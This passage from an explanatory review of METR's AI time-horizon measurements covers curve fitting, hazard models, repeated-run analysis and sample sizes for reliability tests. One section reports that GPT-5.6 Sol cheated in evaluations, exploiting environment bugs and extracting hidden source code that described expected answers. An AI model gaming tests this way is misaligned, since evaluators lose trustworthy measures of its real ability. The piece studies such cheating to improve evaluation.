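Barry tried several other curves, including ones that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and ones with no fixed shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results were within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

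He thinks the choice of tasks matters more. When he left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. *How to game the METR plot* describes an earlier case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The estimate was that low because the model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down.

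The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. His rough correction, which he considers very uncertain, lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon by 9%.

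A separate analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. But counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its average, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's growth rate is more secure than any single horizon because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the trend unchanged.

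#### Whether the 80% horizons are ten times too long

Jonas Moss argued in February 2026 that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. He starts from the fact that tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

An 80% horizon can then mean the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks picked at random. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on the easiest third of 30-minute tasks, 80% on the middle third and 20% on the hardest. Its horizon is 30 minutes under the first definition but shorter under the second, because its average success rate across all 30-minute tasks is only 66%. Moss prefers the second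 definition because users don't get to choose tasks of average difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gave him an 80% horizon of less than a minute, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

In his reply, Barry agreed that the definition based on random tasks is the right one, but argued that METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard ones included, so their spread in difficulty makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. His own Bayesian model, which used the same definition as Moss, produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. A task recorded as 10 minutes that really takes 40 will look unusually hard for its length.

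Nguyen and Fithian also average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. Their success curves for the strongest models almost match an ordinary logistic curve with a shared slope, which would be hard to explain if the logistic curve's 80% horizons were ten times too long. Moss's distinction is sound, but the correction he derives from it is probably much too large.

#### Whether each doubling means the same thing

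Nguyen and Fithian mainly criticize METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all models. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat range differ in difficulty, but human time hardly predicts which are harder.

A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to their fit, a model with a 15-minute horizon does only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length. The horizon grows this much with little gain in reliability because of the measuring scale, not the model.

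Judged by point estimates, their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. METR had tried flexible curves before without success, probably because it fitted one to each model separately. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding changes the 50% horizons of current models little. It matters more for their 80% horizons. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies inside the flat range, where a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

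Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the results, suitably rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost exactly. But they warn that difficulty might level off again, or rise steeply, on tasks longer than those METR has measured. In a January 2026 post for METR, before either critique appeared, one of the original paper's main authors conceded some of these points. He stood by the core results but wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

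### How the scoring of cheating changes a horizon

The definition of success can matter more than the choice of curve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

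| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

All these figures come from the same runs, so the model's accuracy at each step is the same in every row. Converting the horizons into error rates would still give results that differ by a factor of more than 20.

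METR's standard rule suits someone who wants to know how often the model delivers an honest solution. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it by permitted means, so the rule can understate the model's ability. Leaving out the cheating runs avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50%. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

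METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. It also believes the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a developer could change a model's measured horizon by rewording the instructions.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

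In September 2026, OpenAI described how it uses AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had made little progress on the company's own research tasks. His evidence was that their 80% horizon on those tasks was flat. METR's horizons, by contrast, had been doubling every few months.

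The 50% horizon can rise while the 80% horizon stays flat, even on the same tasks. If the 50% horizon rises from 4 hours to 8 while the 80% horizon stays at 30 minutes, the slope β falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The model completes more long tasks but is no more reliable on half-hour ones. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because METR's 80% horizons have also risen.

The kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score them. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did find similar growth outside METR's own suite, with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months.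 But answers in those fields are easy to check, which is often not true of research. The weak results on METR's judgment tasks in November also suggest that the kind of task matters.

Task selection could also flatten the line. If OpenAI's researchers choose their models' tasks, they may pick harder ones as the models improve, and the success rate at a given task length could stay level even though the models have become more capable. Running old and new models on a fixed set of research tasks would rule this out.

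Naam's reading is therefore compatible with METR's trend, but it is a reason not to assume that the trend extends to research work. How strong a reason depends on how OpenAI chose and scored the tasks. A later METR report found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That doesn't settle whether the trend extends to research work, because an index of benchmark scores can rise quickly while success on a particular company's research tasks does not.

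### Why longer tasks are harder

What we can infer about error rates from a longer horizon depends on why models fail at longer tasks. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a short essay that draws on its author's experience at METR, lists possible reasons and calls for experiments to distinguish them.

Longer tasks can be harder for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. They tend to be less well defined and to require more judgment. A one-minute programming task might be a single database query, while an eight-hour task involves design decisions that are hard to score. Longer tasks may also require specialised knowledge, such as cryptography. The author doubts that this need for knowledge explains much of METR's results, because models already know a great deal about the fields it tests. If it did, training a model in cryptography could add hours to its horizon without making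 it more reliable at anything it could already do.

The author thinks people often overlook time and resource management. A five-minute script needs little planning, but getting the best result from eight hours of machine-learning experiments requires deciding how to spend the remaining time and computing power. Models are poor at judging how long their work takes and often persist with a failing approach. An agent with these weaknesses could carry out every step correctly and still run out of time.

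The other two hypotheses concern what happens as steps accumulate. One is that long runs may take models into situations unlike their training, or fill their context with their own mistakes, leading to self-conditioning. The other is that each step may carry some risk of failure, as in Ord's half-life model. The author believes this risk is part of the explanation but cautions against treating human time as proportional to an agent's steps. A constant risk per step also can't explain why a model's horizon differs between fields, unless the risk or the number of steps differs too.

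## Whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task

Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent is no more likely to fail late in a task than early on. In early 2026, a second analysis of METR's data persuaded him that the risk falls as a task goes on. A third, published in November, proved that METR's curves aren't enough to distinguish the two possibilities. The answer affects how large a drop in errors a longer horizon implies. Doubling the horizon takes a modest cut in the risk if the risk falls during a task, but a much larger cut if it rises.

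### Ord's half-life

In discussing METR's time horizons, Ord asked why an agent that can do an 8-hour task would fail at a 16-hour one, since the longer task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. His answer was that the agent has to get through both halves, so its chance of success on the longer task is the square of its chance on the shorter one.

Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of the time a task takes a human, and drew the resulting exponential curves over METR's graphs for six agents. He judged that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many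 subtasks, any one of which can fail the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard they would have succeeded at only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve combined people of different ability, which makes success fall more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard. In a footnote, he warned that differences between tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

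### Hamilton's Weibull curve

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale of task lengths, and the *shape parameter* k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and doubles if k is 2.

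The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape k | 1-minute tasks | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 93% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 84% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 86% | 74% | 50% | 31% | 20% |

A lower k means more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones, so it isn't better or worse in itself.

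Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, compared with about 0.37 for people. He concluded that models "get better over time" rather than deteriorating as errors accumulate. He also inferred that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models have a higher background risk throughout. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

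He acknowledged that this analysis could not separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, because longer tasks in METR's data are also harder. He also reported that the Weibull curve fitted better than the logistic for seven models and worse for seven others.

In February, Ord accepted that hazards decline and withdrew his hypothesis, because the Weibull curve's k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can't fit worse.

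That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all attempted tasks from the same suite, and any feature of those tasks that lowers the fitted k would lower it for all of them. Ord was also puzzled that the estimated k for Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other agents. A human-like k would explain why the model had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

### What the shape implies about error rates

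In the web version of his 2025 essay, Ord adds that reducing the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true only if the hazard is constant. With a Weibull curve, dividing the hazard by c multiplies every horizon by c^(1/k).

An agent therefore has to divide its hazard by 2^k to double its horizon. That is a cut of 34% if k is 0.6, 50% if k is 1, and 75% if k is 2. Converting a longer horizon into a lower failure rate requires the k that applies within each task, but Hamilton estimated k from a curve that compares different tasks.

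### How differences between tasks look like a falling hazard

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard tasks and 160 minutes on the easy ones, and its hazard is constant within each task. The last column shows the predictions from a single half-life chosen to match the overall result for 10-minute tasks.

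| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | Single half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 40 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 80 minutes | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |

The hazard does not fall within any task, but it would appear to if someone read the combined results for all tasks as the agent's progress through one long task. The agent would seem to have a 27% chance of failing in the first 10 minutes, a 20% chance in the next 10, an average chance of about 12% per 10 minutes between 20 and 40 minutes, and about 6% per 10 minutes between 40 and 80. The average hazard falls because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the successes as task length increases, about a third at 10 minutes and 7% at 40.

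A Weibull curve through the results for 10 and 40 minutes has a k of about 0.66, which is within Hamilton's range for leading models. His estimates could therefore come from a constant hazard in every task, as Ord first proposed, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Demographers see the same effect in mortality. The frailest people tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if no individual's risk does.

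### Why a curve can't settle the question

Zhao shows that the problem extends beyond this example. In Zhao's model, the hazard has the same Weibull shape, k, within every task, but its level is proportional to the task's difficulty. If a Weibull curve fitted across tasks has a k of 0.6, the k within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number. In one simulation with a constant hazard in every task (k = 1), the fitted k was 0.53.

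The same holds for METR's logistic curve, where the lower limit is the slope, β. A curve with β = 0.8 could come from a k of 0.8, 1 or 2 within each task. The hazard would fall during a task if k were 0.8, stay constant if it were 1 and rise if it were 2, but the curve would be the same in all three cases. Attempting more tasks once each would make the curve more precise but wouldn't show which k is correct.

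Mixing easy and hard tasks can flatten a curve but can't make it steeper, so such a mixture couldn't explain the accuracy cliffs in the letter-replacement task. A steep curve is therefore more informative than a flat one, which might only reflect the mix of tasks. In Zhao's model, a slope above 1 implies that the hazard rises within tasks. A slope is above 1 when the 50% horizon is less than four times the 80% horizon. In METR's older data, o3 and GPT-5 have estimated slopes just above 1, but Zhao gives no confidence intervals for them.

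Hamilton's comparison with people has the same weakness. The k of 0.37 for people is also only a lower limit, and the human data combine different people as well as different tasks. The difference between this k and the models' values therefore isn't good evidence that people correct more of their errors than models do, although they may.

### What a second run adds

Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish a falling hazard from differences between tasks. In the example, two runs of a hard 20-minute task both succeed 6% of the time (25% × 25%), and two runs of an easy one both succeed 84% of the time (92% × 92%). The average is 45%, the same as the single-run success rate on 40-minute tasks. These rates should match if the hazard is constant, because two 20-minute runs then carry the same total risk as one 40-minute run, whether the task is easy or hard.

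The *cumulative hazard*, H(t), is the total risk of failure built up by time t. If a task has difficulty Z, one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z·H(t)), and two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z·H(t)). Two runs therefore both succeed as often as one run of an equally difficult task that is long enough to double H. With a Weibull hazard of shape k, that task is 2^(1/k) times as long. This multiple, the *length ratio*, is 2 for a constant hazard, more than 2 for a falling one, and less than 2 for a rising one.

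The next table gives four explanations for the same task-length curve. Under each one, a single run of a 20-minute task succeeds 58% of the time.

| What happens within each task | How tasks of equal length differ | Two 20-minute runs both succeed | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls | Not at all | 34% | 4.5 |
| Hazard is constant | As in the example | 45% | 2 |
| Hazard rises in proportion to time | More than in the example | 51% | 1.4 |
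| Agent always succeeds or always fails | As much as possible | 58% | 1 |

Zhao also proves a version that doesn't depend on the Weibull curve. If the average hazard up to each point in a task never rises, doubling the task's length at most doubles the cumulative hazard, so the length ratio must be at least 2. A ratio reliably below 2 is therefore evidence that the average hazard rises somewhere, though it doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout the task.

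### What METR's repeated runs show

METR's data suit this method because each model attempts each task several times, usually with the same outcome. Zhao uses this agreement as evidence about the hazard, whereas Nguyen and Fithian treat it as redundancy and give repeated runs less weight.

Zhao analysed two releases of METR's data. The older, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks and enough data to analyse 33 models. The newer, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks and enough data to analyse 20 models. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

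No model showed a falling hazard in either release. Zhao repeated the analysis with different task subsets, weightings and pairs of runs. None of the more than 600 resulting confidence intervals lay entirely above a length ratio of 2. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one.

Some results suggest that the hazard rises for the strongest models. Zhao counts a model as frontier if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes, which gives five models in the older release and ten in the newer one. The main threat to these results is that runs launched together may fail together, perhaps because of the same server fault. This would make the runs agree more and lower the length ratio, even if the hazard were constant. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches, counting a new batch whenever start times were at least an hour apart.

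The table shows those estimates, converted from Zhao's figures for 1/k, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A dash means there is no estimate.

| Model | Length ratio, older release | Length ratio, newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15–1.70) | – |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13–1.70) | 1.38 (1.16–1.84) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09–1.45) | 1.36 (1.17–1.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12–1.73) | – |
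| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02–1.52) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 1.59 (1.29–2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.43 (1.21–1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.48 (1.21–2.07) |

All five intervals from the older release are below 2, as are three of the five from the newer one. In the older release, two GPT-5 runs on tasks of a given length both succeeded about as often as a single run did on tasks only 23% longer. With a constant hazard, those tasks would have been twice as long.

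Results from the newer release are less consistent. With all pairs of runs included, nine of its ten frontier models had intervals below 2. None did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, nor did any of the six models with enough data on the tasks with estimated times.

Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all models, the median length ratio was 1.58 on the full set, 1.72 on tasks timed with people, and 1.97 on tasks with estimated times. The last figure is almost exactly what a constant hazard predicts. Both subsets gave higher values than the full set, so combining two kinds of task may have created part of the apparent rise in hazard. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but doesn't establish either. Random errors in the recorded times would tend to raise the length ratio, so by themselves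 they would hide a rising hazard rather than create a false appearance of one.

One check of Zhao's model repeats the comparison with three runs instead of two. If the model is right, both comparisons should give the same k. The two values of k differed significantly for 5 of 20 models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one. Those 3 did not include any of the older release's five frontier models.

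### What the analysis has to assume

The calculation assumes that runs of a task are independent once we account for the task's difficulty. Comparing batches deals with faults that affect one batch, but not with those that recur in every batch. For the five frontier models in the older release, Zhao calculates that a leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 between runs would be enough to make a constant hazard look like a rising one. That is a strong correlation, but the available test for leftover correlation is weak, detecting it at most 13% of the time in simulations where its true value was 0.1.

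The analysis also assumes that METR's logistic curve is the right shape and that tasks vary in difficulty by the same amount at every length. The second assumption could be wrong if short tasks are all fairly routine while long ones range from tedious to very hard. The tasks to run again must also have been chosen without regard to the results. Zhao reports many intervals without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few could be below 2 by chance.

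The most important assumption is that a long task starts out like a short one, so that an agent is as likely to fail in the first hour of a two-hour task as in a one-hour task of similar difficulty. METR's data can't be used to test this because no task appears at more than one length.

There are reasons to doubt this assumption. METR leaves out tasks that split easily into independent parts, where the assumption would be most plausible. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is also hard to reconcile with it, because an agent would have fifteen times as long to fail if a 30-minute task were a 2-minute task continued.

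Without this assumption, a length ratio below 2 means only that the chance of failure grows faster than human time across tasks. This can happen even if the hazard doesn't rise as the agent works. For example, a two-hour task might require a judgment that a one-hour task doesn't, and the agent might get it wrong every time.

The result may have little to do with deterioration, as an extreme case shows. Suppose an agent never makes a careless mistake but fails whenever a task requires a skill it lacks. If longer tasks are more likely to require such a skill, and half of all 200-minute tasks do, the agent's task-length curve could be exactly exponential with a half-life of 200 minutes, and Ord's model would fit it perfectly. Yet every run of a given task would have the same outcome, so the length ratio would be 1, which is the strongest possible sign of a rising hazard under Zhao's method.

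The running-sum and letter-replacement experiments avoid some of these problems because each varies only the length of one kind of task. Zhao recommends a similar design for agents, with repeated attempts at shorter and longer versions of the same task.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The central proof is short and follows from established results in statistics, so other researchers can verify it easily. The reanalysis of METR's data involves many more choices and needs an independent check, which the public code makes possible. The conclusion that Hamilton's curves don't establish a falling hazard is therefore much more secure than the evidence for a rising one.

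### When several runs all have to succeed

Because runs on the same task tend to agree, the result of one run helps predict the next. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent has a 58% chance of completing a 20-minute task. If it succeeds once, its chance of succeeding again on the same task is 77% (the 45% chance of two successes divided by 58%), because the task is probably easy. After a failure, the chance that another attempt succeeds is below 58%.

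Merlet Echavarría (2026), in a preprint titled *The reliability gap*, used METR's data to measure success across four runs. Zhao reports that the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the older release, and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. By this measure, an agent with an ordinary horizon of four hours would have a horizon of about an hour and 40 minutes.

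The drop is substantial, but smaller than we would expect if outcomes varied freely from run to run. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and METR's curve had a slope of 0.8, the horizon for four successes would be eight times shorter. If tasks differed in difficulty but the hazard was constant within each one, it would be four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the measured figures correspond to a k of about 1.6, which is consistent with Zhao's estimates. This agreement isn't independent support for those estimates, because both analyses use the same runs and Merlet Echavarría doesn't study the hazard within tasks.

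### What the choice of model changes in a forecast

In *Three hazards under one horizon*, another preprint that Zhao discusses, Mahendrakar (2026) argues that the trend in 50% horizons hardly depends on which account of failure is right, but every forecast of high reliability depends on it. He also thinks the competing accounts describe different levels of the same data, such as single steps, single tasks and whole sets of tasks.

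As with the letter-replacement curves, different formulas give similar 50% horizons but diverge at the ends of the curve. The table shows how this affects a forecast in which every horizon doubles every four months and the curve keeps its shape. It lists how much later the 80% and 99% horizons would reach a given length than the 50% horizon.

| Curve | Delay for 80% success | Delay for 99% success |
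|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 7 months | 24 months |
| Logistic with slope 0.8 | 10 months | 33 months |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 11 months | 41 months |

For someone who needs an agent to complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time, the first curve implies a wait of two years after the agent's 50% horizon reaches eight hours, and the last implies almost three and a half years. Curves fitted to METR's data can differ even more. Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic does, a difference of about 17 months at the same rate of growth. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

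The trend in the 50% horizon can be hard to extrapolate even when it is well measured. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss reanalysed METR's data and found that four different patterns of growth fitted it equally well. With steady exponential growth, his 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With accelerating growth, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032.

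More data on very short tasks would help to choose between the curves. Hamilton estimates that if failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000, distinguishing the Weibull from the logistic would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. He also suspects that short tasks differ in kind from long ones, so even that much data might not settle what happens on long tasks.

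## How to test a claim that reliability has improved

Claims that an AI system has become more reliable often rest on one figure, such as a longer horizon or a higher benchmark score. Testing such a claim takes at least two figures, because the horizon can lengthen while the failure rate on short tasks stays the same. A tester has to run the old and new systems on the same tasks and measure each system's 50% horizon and its failure rate on tasks much shorter than the old horizon.

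### Keep everything else the same

The tester must first choose what to count as a step. Wang and colleagues list seven measures of a run's length: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time, changes to outside systems, agents involved and separate sessions. These can diverge widely. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens but involve only simple decisions, while RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, limits runs to eight hours of clock time. The best unit for comparing two systems is one that the task fixes in advance, such as the number of invoices to enter, because the number of actions rises with every retry.

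Both systems also need the same scaffold and output budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring outputs the same way but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The guide formally excludes agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. Running both models in one scaffold compares the models themselves, while running each in its own best scaffold compares the complete systems. If a new model comes with a new scaffold, running the old model in it too shows how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

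A scoring rule can hide errors. At first, Serval gave each reply a single label for its highest-ranking error. Once the count was wrong, that label hid any mistake in processing the record on the same line. After an outside review, Serval rescored each part of every reply separately.

Some failures have little to do with the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then submitted an answer that no agent had written. A new model behind a less sensitive filter would seem more reliable even if it made as many mistakes. Testers should decide how to treat such runs, and runs in which the model cheats, before they see any results.

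### Choose the lengths and score the steps

A good test uses tasks ranging in length from about a tenth of the old system's 50% horizon to beyond the new system's. If the old system has a constant error rate, it should complete 93% of tasks at a tenth of its horizon, 84% at a quarter, 71% at half and 25% at twice the horizon. A steeper curve suggests that success drops sharply around a certain length, and a flatter one may come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The long tasks should be extensions of the short ones, since otherwise a change in difficulty could look like an effect of length.

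Where possible, the tester should also score individual steps, because the outcome of a whole task may reveal little about an early mistake. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) proves this for processes in which each stage loses some of the information about earlier ones. If each stage preserves 70% of the information about an error, only about 3% remains after ten stages, and detecting the error from final outcomes takes about 35 times as many runs as it would if no information were lost. Step scores should separate new errors from those caused by earlier mistakes, and the tester should calculate the hazard for the early, middle and late parts of a run.

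If a language model does the scoring, its judgments add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that standard errors, which measure how much a result would vary by chance, were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. More data made the problem worse, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error without correcting the judge. Scoring some of the runs with several judges and prompts would show how much the result depends on them.

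### Repeat the runs and compare the curves

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the US standards agency's draft guidance, warns against presenting single-run results as proof of reliable capability. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much single runs vary. They tested three models with two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks, repeating each setting ten times, for 60,000 runs. Each agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best attempts at the full set. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 attempts at the full set per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

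Those numbers cover only chance variation on a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about a whole kind of work concerns the wider population, and repeating the same tasks can't show whether those tasks represent it. A single task can also decide a comparison. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 over five tasks, but it led by 0.300 on one task and was slightly behind on the other four combined.

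Both systems should attempt the same tasks so that the tester can compare them task by task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for this paired comparison as the standard deviation of the differences between their scores, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose an old system fails 45 of 250 tasks and a new one fails 25, including 20 that the old one also failed. The improvement is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1 points if the tester pairs the results and 3.1 points if not. The unpaired comparison would need about twice as many tasks to be equally precise.

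A tester can estimate the uncertainty of a whole curve by drawing a random sample of the tasks, allowing repeats, refitting both curves, and doing this thousands of times. Results for the same task aren't independent, so each draw has to keep them together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm.

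The tester should name one short length and one horizon in advance as the main comparisons. If five independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

### How many steps and runs are enough

Suppose an old system gets 0.2% of its steps wrong and a new one 0.1%. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (95% confidence) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, plans tests with a formula of this type:

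n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and n is the number of steps per system. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 95% confidence and 80% power. With error rates of 0.002 and 0.001, n is about 23,500.

This many steps are needed because errors are rare. In 23,500 steps, the old system would make about 47 errors and the new one about 24, a difference just large enough to tell them apart. Detecting a drop from 0.02% to 0.01% would take ten times as many steps, and detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.18% would take about 744,000.

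If the tester records only whether each run succeeds, the same formula applies to the success rates of complete runs. The table gives the sample sizes for error rates of 0.2% and 0.1%.

| Steps per run | Runs per system | Total steps per system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,360 | 23,600 |
| 100 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 500 | 65 | 32,500 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 51,000 |

Scoring every step of a 100-step run only slightly reduces the number of runs needed, because most runs contain at most one error. The reduction is larger for 1,000-step runs, where a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish one error from five. Long runs require the fewest repetitions, but their results apply to short tasks only if the error rate is constant, which the test should also check.

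#### Correlated errors

All these figures assume independent errors. If errors cluster in certain runs, each additional step from the same run adds less information. The required number of steps increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of steps per run and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same run. For 100-step runs, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the requirement to about 47,000 steps, and a correlation of 0.05 raises it to about 140,000. Stopping the count at the first error in each run removes the effects of inherited errors and self-conditioning.

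Repeated runs of one task are correlated too. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each task 13 times, and correlation reduced the effective number of runs by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. The 13 runs therefore gave about as much information as one to five independent runs. In such cases, adding new tasks helps much more than repeating old ones.

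#### Short tests and findings of no change

Near-perfect scores on short tests, like those on the first turns of the running sums, give little information about either the error rate or the horizon. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 100 ten-step tasks is compatible with a per-step error rate of 0.3% and a 50% horizon of only 231 steps.

Showing that reliability has not changed also takes a large sample, because a test that detects no difference may have been too small to find one. Testers need to choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans a test with 288 paired comparisons over 144 tasks. That test could detect a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points, but showing that a difference is below 5 points could take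 the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs.

### What the four outcomes support

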